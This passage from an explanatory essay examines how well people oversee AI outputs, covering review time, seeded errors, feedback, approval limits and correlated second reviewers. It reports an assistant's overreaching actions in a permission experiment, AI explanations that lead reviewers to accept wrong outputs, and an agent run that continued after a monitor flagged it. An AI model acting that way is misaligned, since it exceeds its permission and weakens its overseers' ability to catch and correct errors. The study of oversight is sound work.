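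Spending more time on each prediction helped, but with diminishing returns. In 100 seconds, a person could check ten reversed predictions for 10 seconds each and catch 4.8 on average, or check four for 25 seconds each and catch 2.7. As in the 400-minute example, longer checks are worthwhile only if the reviewer has some indication of where the errors are.

The second experiment used the AI's own confidence for this. Its 479 participants each made 40 predictions. The AI had high confidence on half of these and low confidence on the other half. The table shows the four groups who saw the AI's predictions.

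| Time per prediction | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| 25 seconds if the AI's confidence was low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and participants saw whether it was low or high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Moving time to the low-confidence predictions made almost no difference by itself. Participants who also saw the AI's confidence caught more of its low-confidence errors, but the experiment cannot show whether they needed the extra time or whether seeing the confidence was enough. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. A fifth group, who had 25 seconds and no AI, were right on 61.8% of the predictions in the last column, so seeing the AI's answer lowered accuracy on those predictions however the time was divided.

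The AI's confidence was a weak guide to which predictions were wrong. The AI was right 60% of the time overall and 70% of the time when its confidence was high, so the low-confidence half of its predictions contained about 10 of its 16 errors, compared with the eight expected in a random half. The unexplained time limits may also have backfired. Participants who got more time only for low-confidence predictions agreed less with the high-confidence ones, and Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants had come to underestimate the AI.

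UK AISI notes that the best policy is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices, so doubtful outputs do not always deserve more time. It lists whether people do this when judging AI outputs as an open question. If a reviewer would learn no more about a legal opinion in 20 minutes than in two, they should spend two and pass it to a lawyer. Agarwal and colleagues tested a policy at the other extreme, in which people spend no time on cases where the AI is confident.

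### Fewer requests for approval

Asking people about fewer actions also saves time. In Yan's experiment on permission rules, described earlier, seven of the AI assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The table compares the experiment's three arrangements.

| Who decides | Requests per person | Share of requests that overreached | Overreaching requests that people approved | Overreaching actions that went ahead |
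|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 39% | 40% | 40% |
| A model chooses what to ask the user | 10.0 | 70% | 46% | 46% |
| The user's own standing rules | 10.9 | 52% | 67% | 60% |

People who reviewed only the actions a model selected refused no more of the overreaching ones than people who had to judge all 18 actions. The model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that overreached.

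Of the 140 rules people set, 114 were "ask". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under people's own rules, 133 did so because the user said yes when asked, and 15 because a rule allowed them. Both of the day's actions that read private information overreached, so a "never" rule for reading private information would have blocked them without getting in the way of the task. Only 10 of the 35 people chose that rule.

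Some of the high approval rate may be due to selection, since the wariest people had already forbidden some actions and never saw those requests. But selection cannot explain the last column, which includes the actions that rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, though the experiment did not test this. The people who wrote rules felt about as much in control as the other groups.

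Yan assigned some of the later participants to the rules group instead of randomising them, but the result was similar among the earlier participants. Overreach was not always harmful. Everyone whose rules led to a question about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call, which many users might welcome. The rules did not clearly save time, because writing them took up much of the time people saved by answering fewer requests. People who used rules took 129 seconds in total, compared with 142 for people who judged every action.

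### Known errors among the real ones

Airports already use seeded errors to find out what their baggage screeners miss. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener catches it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

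Screeners at the airport studied caught 88% of the composite images. However, when 51 of them rated 600 of these images, they judged that about 34% showed an object in an unnatural position or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. If screeners caught every unrealistic image because it looked odd, they caught only 82% of the realistic ones. Seeded errors in AI output could have the same weakness, for instance if a planted bug is in a different style from the rest of the agent's code.

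With realistic seeds, an organisation can estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. Suppose it adds 20 seeded errors to the 200 outputs, and the reviewer's quick looks catch four seeds and two real errors. A detection rate of 4/20 implies that there were about 2/0.2 = 10 real errors, so the reviewer missed about eight. If the seeds had been easier to spot than real errors, and the reviewer had caught eight seeds, the same calculation would give only five real errors. Twenty seeds are also too few for a precise estimate, because catching four is compatible with a true detection rate from 6% to 44%, so the organisation would need to combine several weeks of results. It would also need to remove any seeded errors the reviewer missed before anyone used the outputs.

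Seeds can also improve detection, which tends to suffer when real errors are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare letter among similar ones. They mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and told students whether they had found it. In one experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68% to 76%. But when students searched for two letters and all the seeds contained the same one, they got no better at finding the other. Reviewers who regularly see seeded calculation errors might likewise get no better at noticing that an agent has made up a list of discount codes.

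Greater suspicion can also lead reviewers to reject more good outputs. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared one reader whose images included many planted targets with two readers whose images had none, with equal workloads. When the simulated tumours were hard to tell from the background, the planted targets probably raised detection, but they also nearly tripled false alarms, to around 20%. People became more willing to report a tumour but no better at recognising one. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, a far larger change than an organisation would make to a reviewer's queue.

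AI developers have mostly tested their automatic monitors, not the people who review what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo planted failures in records of agents' work to see what the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss, but that no company has run, or at least published, a comparable test of human reviewers. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in permission prompts, whose participants were paid testers. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and people. They warn that such tests probably overstate detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

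### Telling reviewers what they missed

Reviewers who learn about errors they missed can correct an inflated view of their own checking, but how often they get this feedback may matter. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for rare or common targets. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "nothing there", and this shift was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every item.

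Caruso and colleagues suggest that this is because nearly all the feedback confirms that an output had no errors. In the 400-minute example, a reviewer who was told whether each output was correct would hear "correct" 190 times and "wrong" ten times. Feedback given in summaries showed no such effect, but all the evidence on summaries comes from one publication. The experiments with and without feedback also differed in other ways, so the feedback may not have caused the difference in results.

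Becker and colleagues concluded from their last experiment that seeded targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. Accurate feedback on every output teaches reviewers that errors are rare, which may improve their estimate of the AI but also make them quicker to approve outputs and so more likely to miss errors. A monthly report listing only the errors a reviewer missed, with the resulting detection rate, might avoid repeatedly reassuring them that outputs are correct. None of these experiments involved AI output, so this approach still needs testing.

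### Limits on volume and speed

An organisation can let outputs that nobody has time to review go through unread, or it can make them wait by limiting how much a reviewer may approve in a day. If the reviewer spends 20 minutes on each output, about 19 go through each day and 0.5% of them are wrong. At two minutes each, 198 go through and 4% are wrong. The longer check cuts the error rate to an eighth but lets through only about a tenth as many outputs, so the limit suits changes to a payment system better than drafts of a newsletter.

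Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, also treats human approval as a limited supply. In a simulation of a reviewer who tires, the benefit of oversight rose and then fell as requests increased, as would be expected if extra requests add some protection at first but eventually wear the reviewer out. The simulation used no human data, and Turan names a study of real reviewers as the next step. Organisations therefore do not yet know the number of requests at which the benefit peaks, which they would need to set a limit.

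A minimum reading time is easy to enforce but does not guarantee reading. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites earlier work in which making people search for longer in a difficult task did not reduce the number of targets they missed. People in the student-prediction experiment also could not move on early, but they caught more errors when they had more time. They had just practised on 15 cases with the answers, which may have helped them use the extra seconds. Mitchell and colleagues favour rotating people between tasks to protect their attention, which addresses fatigue more directly than a timer does.

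Limits also have to work when volume suddenly rises. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week. Clearing them would take almost two years at that pace, although the company would presumably find more reviewers. Agents can continue to act in the meantime. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A limit on approvals would not have helped, because the agent did not have to wait for approval.

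### A second reviewer

Suppose two people review the same 100 wrong outputs and each catches 40%. If their misses are independent, the second person catches 40% of the 60 that the first missed. That adds 24, for a total of 64.

Now suppose both read the same AI explanation, which defends 50 of the wrong outputs so well that neither reviewer ever rejects them. Each catches 80% of the other 50, so each still catches 40 errors alone. Together they catch 50 × (1 − 0.2²) = 48, and the second reviewer has added only eight. In general, the second reviewer adds a share

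*d*(1 − *d*)(1 − *ρ*)

of all errors, where *d* is the detection rate of each reviewer and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses.

| Relation between the misses | Correlation (*ρ*) | Errors the second reviewer adds | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 24 | 64 |
| Both misled by the same explanation | 0.67 | 8 | 48 |
| Identical | 1 | 0 | 40 |

Each reviewer detects 40% of errors in every row, so measuring them separately would not reveal the problem. The organisation would have to give both reviewers the same seeded errors and count how many both miss. It should also count false rejections. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of good outputs and one objection is enough to block an output, together they block almost 10% of good outputs.

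Nobody appears to have run this experiment with two people reading the same AI explanation. In the fact-extraction experiment described earlier, readers of AI explanations caught only 40% of wrong answers, but the published averages do not show whether they missed the same ones. Evidence from visual search is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites work by Wolfe and colleagues in which two searchers tended to miss the same rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite another study in which a second searcher helped.

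Misses can also overlap when the first reviewer is a machine. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that even untrained people can spot some of the pairs of faces that a recognition system wrongly matches. But when the system used its strictest setting, people's detection rate fell by more than half, probably because the remaining false matches were between people who look very much alike. Suppose a stricter setting reduces false matches from 100 to 10, and human detection falls from 60% to 25%. The number that get past both the system and the human reviewers falls from 40 to 7.5, but anyone who still assumed 60% detection would expect four.

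Suppose one reviewer has spent two minutes on each of 200 outputs and caught two errors, and a colleague has another 400 minutes. By quickly checking everything again, the colleague would catch 1.6 of the remaining eight errors if the two reviewers' misses are independent, and fewer if they are correlated. By thoroughly checking only the 20 riskiest outputs, the colleague would catch about 4.3, assuming the first reviewer caught errors evenly across the batch. If the colleague repeats the full review anyway, the two reviewers' misses should overlap less when the colleague works from the source documents or runs new tests, without seeing the explanation or the first verdict.

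### What the EU requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to monitor these systems for anomalies, interpret their outputs, override or disregard those outputs, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias and overreliance.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision. The reviewer with 400 minutes who spends two on each output will still miss eight of the ten errors, even if they know all about automation bias and concentrate on every output. To find out whether oversight works, an inspector could ask how many minutes reviewers spend on each output, what share of deliberately planted errors they catch, and how many randomly chosen outputs they have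 checked thoroughly since the AI last changed.
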